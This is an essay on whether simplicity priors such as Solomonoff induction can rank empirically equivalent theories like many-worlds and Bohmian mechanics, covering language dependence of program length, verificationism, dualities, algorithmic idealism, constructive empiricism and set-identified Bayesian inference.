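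Many-worlds would need less code if someone could derive the Born rule from the Schrödinger equation alone. Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal attempts this. In it, large worlds destroy very small ones, and Hanson hopes that counting the survivors will give the right frequencies. Physicists have not generally accepted any such derivation. Readers of *Decoherence is Simple* disagreed about whether the lack of one favours collapse. One thought that a collapse theory at least gives a coherent account of the Born rule. Another replied that it merely asserts that collapses follow the rule, and that a supporter of many-worlds can equally assert that our part of the universe does.

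A defender of Yudkowsky's argument can reply that the code for finding the physicist is not part of the theory. A city map doesn't get more complicated because its owner has to say where she is standing, and any large universe requires some kind of address, whether it has one world or many. The reply seems right about the physicist's address but less right about the weights of the worlds. Many-worlds makes no predictions without a rule connecting those weights with experience, so at least that rule has to count towards the theory's length.

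### Rewriting one theory as another

Programmers can rewrite a program without changing its output, which is a problem for anyone who wants to identify a theory with a program. Physicists have two standard ways to calculate how a weight bounces on a spring, and both give the same motion. In Lagrangian mechanics, they consider whole paths and look for one whose action stays the same, to a first approximation, when they change the path slightly. The action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over time. In Hamiltonian mechanics, they keep track of position and momentum and use the total energy to calculate how both change over time.

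A programmer could turn a Lagrangian program into a Hamiltonian one through small changes, none of which affects the output. If the result were 20 bits shorter, the description-length prior would make Hamiltonian mechanics about a million times as probable as Lagrangian mechanics. But physicists regard these as two ways to do the same calculation, and it would be odd to call one almost certainly true and the other almost certainly false.

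An obvious way to avoid this is to measure each theory by the length of the shortest program that gives its predictions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations then have equal lengths, but so do many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, if they make the same predictions.

Supporters of the view can answer that the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian are formulations of one theory, and that the theory's length should be that of its shortest formulation. On this answer, many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics are two theories because their claims about what exists conflict. I may want a theory to describe what is inside a sealed box as well as predict what comes out of it. This answer is reasonable, but it requires a test for whether two programs state the same theory, and counting bits doesn't provide one.

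Another answer is that Solomonoff's method adds up the weights of equivalent theories, so even if A and B count as a single hypothesis about observations, each contributes its own share of that hypothesis's probability. In language 1, A contributes about 99.9%.

Critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that these shares mean anything. No forecast depends on them, so someone still has to argue that a formulation's share of the total is the probability that the world is as the formulation describes. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* suggests that a practical version of its method might merge programs that make identical predictions. Merging them would save computing time and leave every forecast unchanged, but it would eliminate the separate shares.

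Each theory's share of the probability also depends on how one counts programs within a single language. One could count only the shortest program that states the theory, or add up the weights of all the programs that state it. Müller recalls in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* that for strings of bits these two measures agree up to a constant. The constant can still matter when theories are similar in length. Suppose A has one program, of 100 bits, and B has 2,048 different programs of 110 bits each. A is 1,024 times as probable as B if only the shortest program counts, but B is twice as probable as A if all the programs count.

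### Looking for a privileged language

Once people have agreed on a program, they still have to choose a language to write it in. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had written a doctoral thesis arguing that simplicity is the key to induction, but no longer believed it. One reason given was that, for any two hypotheses, a suitable choice of language can make either one the simpler. A supporter of the view therefore needs a reason to prefer some languages to others, and that reason must be strong enough to decide between equivalent theories of similar length.

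Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. A machine with theory B built into it would fail this test. But nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and Rathmanner and Hutter admit that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

Suppose people did agree, and that any two natural machines could emulate each other with interpreters of at most 200 bits. By the invariance theorem, the log-odds between two theories could still differ by up to 400 bits between natural machines. A lead of 10 bits on one natural machine could therefore be reversed on another, but a lead of more than 400 bits would hold on all of them. This is a real success for the view, because it explains why people can confidently reject a theory that needs a long list of special exceptions without first agreeing on a programming language. The guiding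 equation, at roughly 100 bits, is too short for this argument to count against it.

#### Very small machines

Perhaps a language could have special status because it is extremely small. John Tromp designed one such language, binary lambda calculus, to measure complexity, and built what Grygiel (2014), in *Counting Terms in the Binary Lambda Calculus*, describes as a minimal self-interpreter. The language has only functions, variables and a way to apply one expression to another. According to *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT*, the code for a function begins with 00 and the code for an application begins with 01. A variable is a row of 1s followed by a 0, and the number of 1s shows which surrounding function it belongs to. This code wastes little. Grygiel finds that the number of valid *n*-bit expressions grows roughly like 1.963 to the power *n*, compared with 2 to the power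 *n* for all *n*-bit strings.

Even so, some lengths depend on arbitrary choices. Tromp represents the two values of a bit by two functions that each take two inputs. One returns the first input and has the code 0000110, which is 7 bits long. The other returns the second input and has the code 000010, which is 6 bits long. The lengths differ because Tromp numbers the surrounding functions from the inside outwards. If he had numbered them from the outside inwards, the two lengths would be swapped.

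The differences are larger between machines that Gregory Chaitin, a founder of this field, built using versions of the programming language LISP. He wrote programs to measure the constants in some basic theorems. The constants are much smaller in the third version of *The Limits of Mathematics* than in the book version, which uses a different machine.

| Task | Third version | Book version | Difference |
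|---|---|---|---|
| Combine descriptions of two objects | 56 bits | 140 bits | 84 bits |
| Describe a string by writing each bit twice | 140 bits | 469 bits | 329 bits |
| Describe a string by first describing its length | 441 bits | 1,148 bits | 707 bits |

Chaitin didn't build either machine to favour a particular theory. If every program got longer by the same amount on the second machine, the change would cancel when we compare theories, but here the increases range from 84 to 707 bits. Suppose theory A needs the routine in the top row, theory B needs the one in the bottom row, and switching machines otherwise affects both equally. The switch would then move the log-odds by 623 bits. Shorter programs for these tasks may exist, so the true differences could be smaller, but unless they are much smaller, a 10-bit lead doesn't show which theory is more probable.

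#### Weighting all the machines

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* avoids choosing one machine by giving each a weight and updating the weights as data come in. The data can then favour one language over another. Suppose languages 1 and 2 start with equal weight. When the data have ruled out every theory except A and B, language 1 will have about 16 times the weight of language 2.

But this doesn't favour A. The averaged odds for A are about 16 to 1 both before and after all these data. Language 1 gains weight because it has a short description of a theory that predicts well, and it would gain exactly as much if the lengths of A and B in that language were swapped. The averaged odds would then favour B throughout. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* shows that updating the weights is equivalent to replacing one universal machine with another, so the updated method still uses a machine that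 depends partly on the starting weights someone chose.

Müller looked for weights that nobody would have to choose. He began with a machine that has a million random bits built in. This machine can emulate an ordinary machine with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate it. Müller therefore hoped to identify unnatural machines by how hard they are to emulate.

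His method is a random walk from machine to machine. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it may process the rest of its input exactly as some other machine processes a whole program. If that other machine is also universal, the walk moves to it and continues with another random bit. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares could serve as weights.

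Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all computers. He constructed an endless series of universal machines, each of which almost always leads to the next, and compared it to a computer virus. For example, if the chances of leaving the series at successive steps are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, a walk that enters it has about a 58% chance of never leaving. A walk that never leaves keeps moving to new machines and doesn't settle into a pattern. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but someone has to choose which set to use.

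A simpler problem would remain even if the walk had settled. In any set of machines, we can swap two outputs, so that every program that printed the statement of A now prints the statement of B, and vice versa. The machines emulate each other exactly as before, so Müller's method can't distinguish the new set from the old one. But if A was 10 bits shorter than B before the swap, it is 10 bits longer afterwards. Müller calls such swaps a renaming of the objects that the strings describe, and he argues that this ambiguity will remain in any attempt to make complexity independent of the machine.

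A supporter of the view may object that the statement of a theory is more than a name for it. The statements of many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics both contain the Schrödinger equation, and a language that swaps the whole statements hides what they have in common. This objection has some force, but it means the ranking has to come from what the statements mean, and not just from how machines process strings.

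#### Starting from what scientists know

One way to bring in meaning is to give the machine existing scientific knowledge as extra input, as Rathmanner and Hutter suggest. Quantum mechanics shows how much the choice of input could matter.

Suppose the input is a standard textbook. It contains the Schrödinger equation, so no theory has to add it. It also defines the probability current, which describes how probability flows through space, so the guiding equation can be stated briefly: each particle's velocity is the current divided by the probability density. Most textbooks also state a collapse rule, so a collapse theory needs almost none of the extra lines of code that Yudkowsky counts against it. The longest addition may now be the many-worlds account of how to find the worlds and why their sizes matter, because textbooks often leave it out. If the textbook were written by a supporter of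 many-worlds, that account would add little. Scientists share a great deal of knowledge, but they would have to agree on a textbook before they could agree on how to rank the theories.

#### Starting from what people can measure

Scorzato tries to connect length with meaning through measurement. He is responding to the argument that simplicity is trivial because one can always invent a language in which a single symbol, say Σ, stands for a theory's entire statement. He answers that a theory's length must include definitions of the things people measure to test it. Someone who starts from Σ may have no short way to define them.

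His main example is a ball on a mushroom-shaped billiard table. In the usual coordinates, position and momentum, the formulas for its motion take about 35 characters, plus a few more for the shape of the table. If we instead describe the ball at every later time by the position and momentum it had at the start, the law of motion shortens to "the coordinates never change". But the motion is chaotic. Balls that start almost together soon travel in very different directions, so a one-millimetre range in the new coordinates breaks up into many separate pieces of the table, each too small to measure. To say where the ball is, we have to translate back into ordinary positions, and the formula for this gets longer with each bounce.

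This is a good reason to distrust a language that has a theory built into it, but it gives us no way to rank theories in the languages that remain. Scorzato concedes that his rule doesn't favour "green" over "grue", since people can measure both. He expects richer theories to be harder to manipulate and thinks reasonable definitions of simplicity will probably agree about them, but he says his argument for this is far from conclusive.

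Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics have the same measurable things, such as spots on a screen. In Bohmian mechanics, a spot appears where a particle arrives, which is a short definition. In many-worlds, a spot has to be defined in terms of the wave function and its separate worlds. Under Scorzato's rule, at least some of the code connecting the wave function to the physicist's recorded observations would therefore count toward the theory's length. This helps determine what to count, but not which total is smaller.

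Scorzato doesn't claim that the shorter theory is more likely to be true, either. He values a concise theory because it shows that people need less information than they might have thought to get the same results. He calls this advantage "completely independent from any reference to reality", so someone can accept it and still have no opinion about the electron's path.

### The reply that data will remove the difference

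Supporters of Solomonoff's method often reply that the choice of language doesn't matter in the long run. The convergence theorems show this only for predictions. People who use language 1 will still disagree with people who use language 2 about whether A or B is more probable.

Neth argues that this reply faces a problem even for predictions, because the approximations that computers can calculate don't always converge with each other. According to Neth, supporters must therefore choose between the exact prior, which has the convergence they want but which no scientist or AI system can use, and a usable approximation, with which the choice of machine may affect predictions forever.

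One solution would be to accept only approximations that give probability zero to the same events, since these do converge. Neth objects that every computable prior rules out some computable pattern, so everyone would have to rule out the same ones in advance. But Solomonoff's prior was attractive because it could learn any computable pattern.

Another reply is that the exact prior represents what an agent believes, and approximations are only tools for calculating and reporting it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have an uncomputable prior. He doubts that a person or a machine can, since it seems plausible that any physical agent can only represent and act on a computable one. Supporters of the reply could dispute this by giving a different account of what it takes to have a prior, a question Neth leaves open.

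Approximation also creates a problem for ranking A and B. There is no general method for finding the shortest statement of a theory, so a computer has to search for a limited time and use the shortest one it has found. Suppose that in language 1, an hour's search finds a statement of A with 125 bits and a statement of B with 115. B is then 1,024 times as probable as A. After a week, the search has found statements with 100 and 110 bits, and A is 1,024 times as probable as B. The odds have changed by a factor of about a million without any new observations, and the people running the search generally couldn't prove that a longer search wouldn't reverse them again.

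## The view that theories with the same predictions do not really differ

If a week of searching for shorter programs can turn odds of 1,024 to 1 for B into the same odds for A, perhaps the odds never reflected a real difference between the two. Verificationism, the theory of meaning held by the logical positivists, an influential group of philosophers in the 1920s and 1930s, would explain why. On this theory, the meaning of a statement consists in the observations that would count for or against it. It follows that two theories are the same if no observation can distinguish them, as Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) put it in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*. Someone who says that the electron took one path and someone who says that it had no single path would then be making the same claim, just as two people would if one said it was 20 °C outside and the other said it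 was 68 °F.

Hardly anyone objects to treating some pairs of theories as the same theory in different words. A biochemistry textbook in French and its German translation contain the same biochemistry, even if one is longer. Quine imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout science, which would make the vocabulary odd but leave the theory the same.

In 1905, Albert Einstein concluded that two different explanations of an electric current describe the same situation. A current flows in a wire loop when the loop and a magnet move relative to each other, and physicists at the time explained it differently depending on which one moved. If the magnet moves and the wire is at rest, an electric field arises around the magnet and drives the current. If the wire moves instead, there is no such field, and an electromotive force arises in the wire. The current is the same either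 way. Einstein's conclusion went further than Galileo's observation that people below deck can't tell whether their ship is moving. Galileo would still have said that one description is true and that we can't find out which.

He could only say this by giving up absolute rest. Taken literally, the two descriptions differ on whether the magnet is really moving. Frost-Arnold and Magnus argue that, outside trivial cases such as translations, calling two theories the same always means removing something whose existence at least one of them seems to imply. They think this is reasonable only when there is a good reason to believe in fewer things. The view therefore has more in common with the preference for shorter theories than it first seems to.

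### Norton's argument from short proofs

The philosopher John Norton reaches a similar conclusion about many pairs of theories without relying on a theory of meaning. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), he replies to philosophers who use pairs of equivalent theories to argue that evidence can never settle which theory is true. He thinks the pairs undermine that argument, because if two theories can easily be proved equivalent, they may be one theory written in two ways.

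A theory has endless observational consequences, so nobody can check them one by one to prove that two theories share them all. The proof needs a manageable description of the consequences, and in practice that description almost always uses the theory's own central terms. If it didn't, those terms would be unnecessary and we could drop them. A proof short enough for a journal article therefore has to match the structure of one theory with the structure of the other. Sometimes everything in each theory has a counterpart in the other. For example, wave mechanics and matrix mechanics, two versions of quantum theory from the 1920s, can be converted into each other, at least when the matrix version is rich enough. In other cases, one theory has a part with no counterpart in the other. That part probably represents nothing physical, because the other theory makes the same predictions without it.

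Norton concludes only that such pairs are "very strong candidates" for being the same theory. Frost-Arnold and Magnus discuss a stronger version, on which such pairs probably are the same theory. Norton also says that nothing forces anyone to agree. In Hendrik Lorentz's theory, clocks slow down and rods shrink when they move through an ether, a medium with its own state of rest. The theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity, but Lorentz continued to insist for years that the ether's state of rest was real.

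Physicists have usually sided with Einstein in such cases. For example, they argued for a long time over several incompatible formulas for how a body's temperature changes when it moves at high speed, and eventually decided that the differences between the formulas corresponded to nothing physical. This history supports Norton, but most of it comes from cases like Lorentz's theory, in which any state of uniform motion would serve equally well as the ether's state of rest and no observation favors one over another. There may be more reason to think a structure is real if it enters the predictions less symmetrically.

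### Hot grids, cold grids and black holes

Dualities are probably the best examples for the view, because they connect theories that look nothing like each other. In De Haro's account, a duality pairs the states and quantities of one theory with those of another, so that the values of the quantities match and the states change over time in corresponding ways. The pairing is purely mathematical, and each theory also needs an interpretation, which specifies what its symbols refer to.

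The Kramers-Wannier duality connects two grids of tiny magnets. Let K be the strength of the bond between neighbours divided by the temperature, in suitable units. A grid with strength K has a partner with strength K*, where

tanh K* = e^(−2K)

If K is 1, K* is about 0.136, so the partner is about seven times as hot. For very large grids, adding ln sinh 2K to the free energy of one partner gives the free energy of the other.

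A more striking example comes from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, where physicists produce a very hot fluid of quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons and neutrons. They wanted to know the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its entropy density but couldn't calculate it from the standard theory of quarks. So they calculated the ratio for a black hole in a five-dimensional world and used an approximate duality to translate the result.

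According to De Haro, whether dual theories make the same predictions depends on how we interpret them. We can fix the meanings of their terms independently of the duality, so that "temperature" means what an ordinary thermometer measures. The hot grid and the cold grid then differ. Or we can start from the duality and reinterpret one theory so that its terms refer to the same things as the matching terms in the other. The theories then imply the same observations, provided the translation is compatible with both interpretations. He adds that we don't have to interpret them this second way.

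De Haro replies that the thermometer objection assumes someone can measure the grid from outside, with an instrument that the theory leaves out. If the theory also describes the thermometer, the duality translates the thermometer along with the grid, much as a measuring rod in special relativity contracts along with whatever moves beside it. The case for treating duals as one theory is therefore much stronger for theories of a whole universe, which has no outside, than for theories of a grid on a laboratory bench. Even then, De Haro's argument is about whether duals have the same observational content. He treats whether they are the same theory as a separate question.

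### Distributions or programs

The view also has a formal version, which depends on what counts as a hypothesis. In Hutter's account of universal prediction, a hypothesis is a probability distribution ν over sequences of observations, with a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. A and B are two descriptions of the same distribution, so they share one weight, and it makes no sense to ask for the odds of one against the other.

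Hutter also describes a predictor that starts from programs. Someone feeds random bits to a universal machine, and M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the sequence x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over every minimal program p whose output begins with x

Here each program produces a single sequence. A theory that gives probabilities corresponds to a family of programs, which all start with the theory's code and continue with random bits that select the results. If A's code is 10 bits shorter than B's, A's family has 1,024 times the weight of B's, so A again ranks above B even though they make the same predictions.

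Hutter notes that the two predictors agree up to a constant factor, and *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that the two constructions define exactly the same set of priors. So no forecast can show whether hypotheses are really distributions or programs. Choosing distributions assumes that A and B don't differ, while choosing programs assumes that they may, and the mathematics supports neither assumption.

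The two formalisms are also harder to separate than they look. Hutter gets his list of distributions from a list of machines, and different machines can compute the same distribution, so the list contains repeats. No general procedure can determine whether any two entries are the same. Someone who thinks A and B are one hypothesis can count repeated entries as one and add up their weights, but that again assumes that theories with the same predictions are the same hypothesis.

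Treating hypotheses as distributions also leaves some quite ordinary statements without probabilities. A distribution over bank records gives a probability to every possible record but none to any motive for a crime. If theories are only distributions over records, the term P(S | T, data) in the formula for latent statements is undefined when S describes a motive. One could enlarge the observations to include the criminal's diary, or what she noticed about her own thoughts. But the formalism doesn't determine how much to include, and whether A and B are the same hypothesis may depend on that choice.

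### A realist and an idealist

Algorithmic Idealism is a radical theory related to this view, since it gives up the external world as a basic part of reality. McQueen and Müller examine it in their July 2026 paper, which is an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree. Müller defends the theory, and McQueen is a realist who thinks we all live in a physical world governed by laws.

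The theory's basic objects are self states, which are patterns containing everything there is to a person at one moment, including unconscious memories. In the simplest model, a self state is a finite string of bits, and the next state adds one more bit. A universal machine gives the chance P(y | x) of moving from state x to state y, which is higher for continuations that make the whole string easier to compress.

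On this theory, a person isn't located anywhere. Suppose that somewhere in the universe, random matter forms a brain in exactly your present state, false memories included. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. A realist may wonder whether you are that brain or the ordinary one on Earth. Müller thinks this question makes no sense, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or those on your right. But he thinks you can sensibly ask what will happen to you next.

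In Müller's theory, a physical world is a useful summary of a person's experiences. Müller proves that, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), those experiences will in the long run follow the probabilities μ that a given computable world would produce. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, so two worlds that produce the same μ get the same bound. If a many-worlds universe and a Bohmian universe would give a person the same experiences with the same probabilities, the theorem doesn't favour either.

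The value of K(μ) still depends on the machine, so Müller, who requires a claim to hold for every universal machine, can mostly make claims only about long strings. He admits that "long" has no exact definition here, and compares this with approximations in physics that work when some quantity is "small".

Müller thinks there are objective facts about a person's chances of moving from one state to another, although other people may have no way to check them. His position therefore differs from ordinary verificationism.

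McQueen's main objection would remain even if everyone used the same machine. He argues that P(y | x) is not well defined, because the theory doesn't explain what these probabilities are probabilities of. If a self moves from state to state, and surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, the theory gives the self about a 50% chance of ending up in each. But it can go to only one, which apparently leaves the other body with nobody inside. If a self is instead just a series of connected states, something has to connect them. In a physical world, continuity in space and time does this, but Müller has removed that world. There are self states of reading the next sentence of their paper, rereading the first sentence, and throwing the paper down, and nothing makes one of these your future.

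Müller answers that the theory doesn't need selves. Both patients after the operation are equally conscious, and the patient can use the probabilities beforehand to work out what to expect. Physicists also use the probabilities of quantum mechanics successfully without agreeing on what they mean. But he concedes that the comparison is limited, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment many times and check the results together, which is not generally possible for private chances. He agrees that the interpretation of these chances needs more work. He also concedes, as came up in the discussion of Boltzmann brains, that people have access to only part of their self state, and that the theory has to explain how they should form expectations from that part. He doesn't think either point requires him to change his postulates, and McQueen concedes nothing in the paper.

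The objection matters for anyone who wants to keep a theory's predictions and discard the rest. A prediction is about what someone will observe, and people normally use the rest of the theory to explain who the observer is and what counts as observing. A physicist's notebook, for instance, is part of the world her theory describes.

### Theories that disagree about what exists

Realists object that many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics can't be the same theory, because only many-worlds implies that other people with your memories saw different results in an experiment you ran last week. The theories contradict each other about this even if no one can check.

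A defender of the view can reply that the contradiction comes from surplus structure. Norton gives an argument of this type against Bohm's theory, though he takes no side and notes that the theory may not be exactly equivalent to standard quantum mechanics. According to this argument, a particle's position shows up only when someone measures it. Standard quantum mechanics can therefore treat the position as coming into being at the measurement, and Bohm has merely projected it back to an earlier time.

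This works less well when the rival is many-worlds. The part that the two theories share doesn't predict what anyone sees until we add either Bohmian mechanics' particles or many-worlds' rule about worlds and their weights. Either addition makes the other unnecessary, but we can't drop both. Dropping only the particles amounts to choosing many-worlds, so it doesn't show that the theories are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* make the more general point that there is no guarantee we can find a formulation that keeps what two rivals share and drops the surplus.

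Quine's own test for whether two theories are the same doesn't help much either. It counts them as one if reinterpreting the predicates of one turns it into the other, as when "electron" and "molecule" are swapped. Two Bohmian universes can have the same wave function but different particle positions. Any statement about the wave function alone has the same truth value in both, so many-worlds, which describes only the wave function, has no translation for "this electron went through the left slit". Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics are also not duals in De Haro's sense, because many Bohmian states would correspond to a single many-worlds state. Quine's test may not be reliable, though. Magnus argues in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals* that it would mishandle important cases.

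Supporters can still say that only the predictions have meaning, so an untranslatable statement about the path has no content to lose. This would settle the matter, but according to the encyclopedia's notes, it requires very strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning. Verificationism also has trouble meeting its own standard, because it is hard to think of an observation that would count for or against its principle. Some positivists answered that the principle was a proposal about how to use the word "meaning", which a realist can reject.

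Frost-Arnold and Magnus give another reason for caution. They compare standard particle physics with the same theory plus an undetectable dragon in someone's garage. If scientists invent a dragon detector in a hundred years and find a dragon where the garage stood, it was presumably there all along, even while people were saying that the two theories were the same. A defender of the view can rightly reply that the theories were never fully equivalent, because a possible observation distinguished them. But then we can seldom be sure that two theories are equivalent, and so seldom be sure that the view applies. Bohmian mechanics is a real example from physics. It requires absolute velocity, so physicists who came to accept it might have to restore something that Einstein removed.

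### The past, and pain that nobody sees

The view also seems to imply that there is no difference between an ancient Earth and one that a creator made recently with all its fossils in place. Norton avoids this conclusion by arguing that the recent-creation theory is a "gratuitous impoverishment" of geology, because it derives its predictions about fossils from an ancient past that, on this theory, never happened. Einstein's theory makes its predictions without an ether, whereas both theories of the Earth need the ancient past to make theirs. This distinction seems fair, and it allows someone to reject the ether and still accept the ancient past.

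Norton also says that the fossils are strong evidence for the ancient past and no evidence for a recent creation. A Bayesian can't quite agree, because the fossils are equally probable under both theories. The preference for an ancient Earth then has to come from the prior, as Norton's remarks on Bayesian methods imply.

Individual events that left no trace are a harder case. Whether a particular dinosaur sneezed at noon on a given day makes no difference to any fossil, so geology doesn't need the sneeze to derive its predictions. Norton offers his test for the structure of theories, but anyone who extended it to single events would have to call the sneeze surplus. Yet the sneeze surely either happened or didn't. A verificationist can reply that someone standing nearby would have heard it, and that possible observations should count as well as actual ones. Quine's criterion makes a similar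 allowance for places and times that nobody can reach.

That reply doesn't work for pain. Suppose a fish died slowly in a drying pool ten thousand years ago. On one theory it was in pain, and on another it moved in exactly the same way but felt nothing. A person beside the pool would have seen the same thing in either case. If only possible outside observations count, the view implies that the two theories have the same content, and so that a fish in agony is no different from a fish that feels nothing. Most people would find this very hard to believe, and many would think the difference matters a great deal.

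Müller's idealism doesn't have this consequence, because in his theory being conscious or not is a property of a self state. He even allows for what he calls probabilistic zombies, cases in which the chances of what you will see happen to a friend differ from the chances of what she will experience. Verificationists could similarly count the fish's own experience as an observation. The two theories would then no longer be observationally equivalent, so verificationists wouldn't have to call them the same. But the fish left no record of what it felt, so everyone else has only data to which both theories give the same probability, and their odds that it was in pain still depend only on their prior.

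## The view that the question should be reported as undetermined

If a biologist reported a 50% chance that the dying fish was in pain, her readers would probably assume the number rested on evidence, as it would if someone had tossed a coin hundreds of times and reported a 50% chance of heads. But no observation supports 50% over 5% or 95%, and supporters of the third view think an honest report has to say so. An extreme number can mislead even more, because a reader who sees a 99.9% probability for many-worlds will naturally assume that it comes from strong experimental evidence.

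A single probability shows which way the evidence points but not its weight, meaning how much of it there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is known to be fair, and about half of its last hundred tosses came up heads. Nobody has tossed the other, and it could have any bias. A Bayesian who sees no reason to favour either side gives heads a probability of one half in both cases.

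Bayesians can answer that the difference appears when new evidence comes in. Another head hardly changes the probability for the first coin but could change it a lot for the second. This works for coins but gives the wrong result for observationally equivalent theories. New evidence never changes the odds between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, so by this standard those odds would be among the best supported in science.

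### Accepting a theory without believing it

Bas van Fraassen has long defended a way to use a theory without taking a position on everything in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which means roughly that what they imply about observable things and events is true. To accept a theory, a scientist needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate and to commit herself to working with it. She can calculate Bohmian particle paths and use them in explanations without having an opinion on whether the paths exist.

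Unlike the verificationists, van Fraassen reads theories literally. On this reading, many-worlds includes the claim that there are other worlds, and that claim is true or false. He calls someone who accepts a theory without believing it to be true or false a scientific agnostic, and someone who believes it to be true a scientific gnostic.

Van Fraassen's doctrine is about the aim of science and doesn't require everyone to be an agnostic. He holds that a belief can be rational as long as it is consistent and coherent with the person's other beliefs, so a physicist can rationally be convinced of many-worlds. But readers of her report can't tell which of her confident statements depend on her prior. So someone can agree with van Fraassen about belief and still want reports to separate what the data support from what the writer has added.

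The philosopher Gideon Rosen found a difficulty for anyone who argues from underdetermination to agnosticism. Present evidence doesn't favour the hypothesis that a theory fits all observable phenomena, past and future, over the hypothesis that it fits everything observed so far. If that were enough reason to suspend judgement, we would also have to suspend it about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A Bayesian can avoid this by suspending judgement only when no possible data would help decide between the hypotheses. "The theory will go on working" and "the theory will fail next year" give different probabilities to next year's observations, so this rule doesn't require suspending judgement between them.

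A Bayesian also has no reason to separate the observable from the unobservable where van Fraassen does. Van Fraassen counts as observable only what people can perceive without instruments, so on his view a cell under a microscope is unobservable and the biologist sees only an image. But the image can be more probable under one theory of the cell than under a rival, and it can then be evidence for the first theory over the second.

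### Why one half is not the same as no opinion

A Bayesian who is agnostic about the electron's path would naturally assign a probability of one half, but one problem is that this number depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes an urn of a hundred marbles whose colours are unknown. If the possibilities are "black" and "not black", treating them equally gives black a probability of 1/2. If they are the eleven basic colour words of English, it gives 1/11.

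The philosopher Jake Chandler makes a similar point about quantities. Climate scientists can describe ice in a cloud by how long it stays there or by how fast it falls, and one is the inverse of the other. Suppose we know only that the ice stays for between one and two hours. If we spread our probability evenly over the times, the chance that it stays for less than an hour and a half is 50%. In suitable units, the fall rate lies between 1/2 and 1, and a stay of less than an hour and a half means a rate above 2/3. If we spread our probability evenly over the rates instead, the chance of such a stay is 67%. Anyone with no opinion about the time should have none about the rate either, but no single distribution is even over both.

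Jon Williamson, who defends single probabilities, replies that a choice of language carries some of our evidence. This is plausible for marbles and clouds, because people choose words that suit the world they live in. It helps less with equivalent theories, because the language would have to carry evidence about which of them is true, and no observation provides any.

### A survey that 40% of people ignore

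Statisticians meet this problem in ordinary work. Suppose a city asks a random sample of residents whether they want a tram line. 60% respond, and half of those say yes. If *m* is the share of the other 40% who would have said yes, the share in the whole city is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × *m*

Since *m* can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies somewhere between 30% and 70%. Sending the survey to a million more people would give the city more precise estimates of the response rate (60%) and the share of respondents who say yes (half), but no information about *m*, because the replies would be the same whether all the silent residents want the tram or none do. The range is called the identified set, meaning all the answers that remain compatible with unlimited data. Limits of this kind are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

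A Bayesian hired by the city would need a prior for *m*. The table shows what she would report after a survey large enough to make sampling error negligible.

| Assumption about people who didn't respond | 90% interval for the whole city | Narrowing due to the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% to 70% | 0% |
| Every value of *m* is equally likely | 32% to 68% | 10% |
| *m* is within 5 points of the respondents' 50%, with every such value equally likely | 48.2% to 51.8% | 91% |

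The survey supplied only the limits of 30% and 70%. The last interval is narrower because of the assumption, although it looks like the result of a careful survey. Even the apparently neutral prior in the middle row gives an interval slightly narrower than the identified set. Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide showed in 2012 that, quite generally, a Bayesian interval ends up inside the identified set as data accumulate.

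### The part of a prior that data never revise

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, turn this into a general method by splitting the prior in two. Let φ stand for whatever determines the probabilities of the data. In the survey, it consists of the response rate and the share of respondents who say yes. The revisable part of the prior is the prior over φ. The unrevisable part is the prior over everything else once φ is known, such as the prior for *m*. For any statement S that depends on both,

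P(S | data) = the sum, over every φ, of P(φ | data) × P(S | φ)

(If φ varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) The data appear only in the first factor. The second factor remains as the statistician specified it, because every possibility with the same φ gives the data the same probability.

*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier 1998) had already explained that this drawback comes with applying Bayes's rule to such problems. A Bayesian can always get an answer if she has a proper prior, but there is "no Bayesian free lunch", since for some quantities the prior and posterior are identical. Her estimate of *m* can still change if her prior connects the two groups. If she expects silent residents to think much like the others, learning that half the others said yes will move her estimate towards one half. How far it moves depends on how strong she assumed the connection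 to be, and the survey replies can't test that assumption.

Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for φ but consider every prior that the model allows for the part that data cannot revise. They then report the lowest and highest posterior probabilities. They prove that the lowest probability of S is the posterior probability that S holds throughout the identified set, and the highest is the posterior probability that S holds somewhere in it. Finding these bounds therefore doesn't require a search through infinitely many priors.

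Suppose the city sent its survey to 1,000 people and wants to know whether at least 29% of residents favour the tram. The answer is yes throughout the identified set if the set's lower end is at least 29%. The lower end is the share of all residents who would respond and say yes, estimated at 30%, give or take about 1.4 points. The probability that at least 29% favour the tram is then at least about 75%, whatever anyone assumes about residents who wouldn't respond. With 10,000 people, it is at least about 98%. But if the city asks whether a majority favour the tram, the probability ranges from close to 0 to close to 1 depending on those assumptions, with either sample size.

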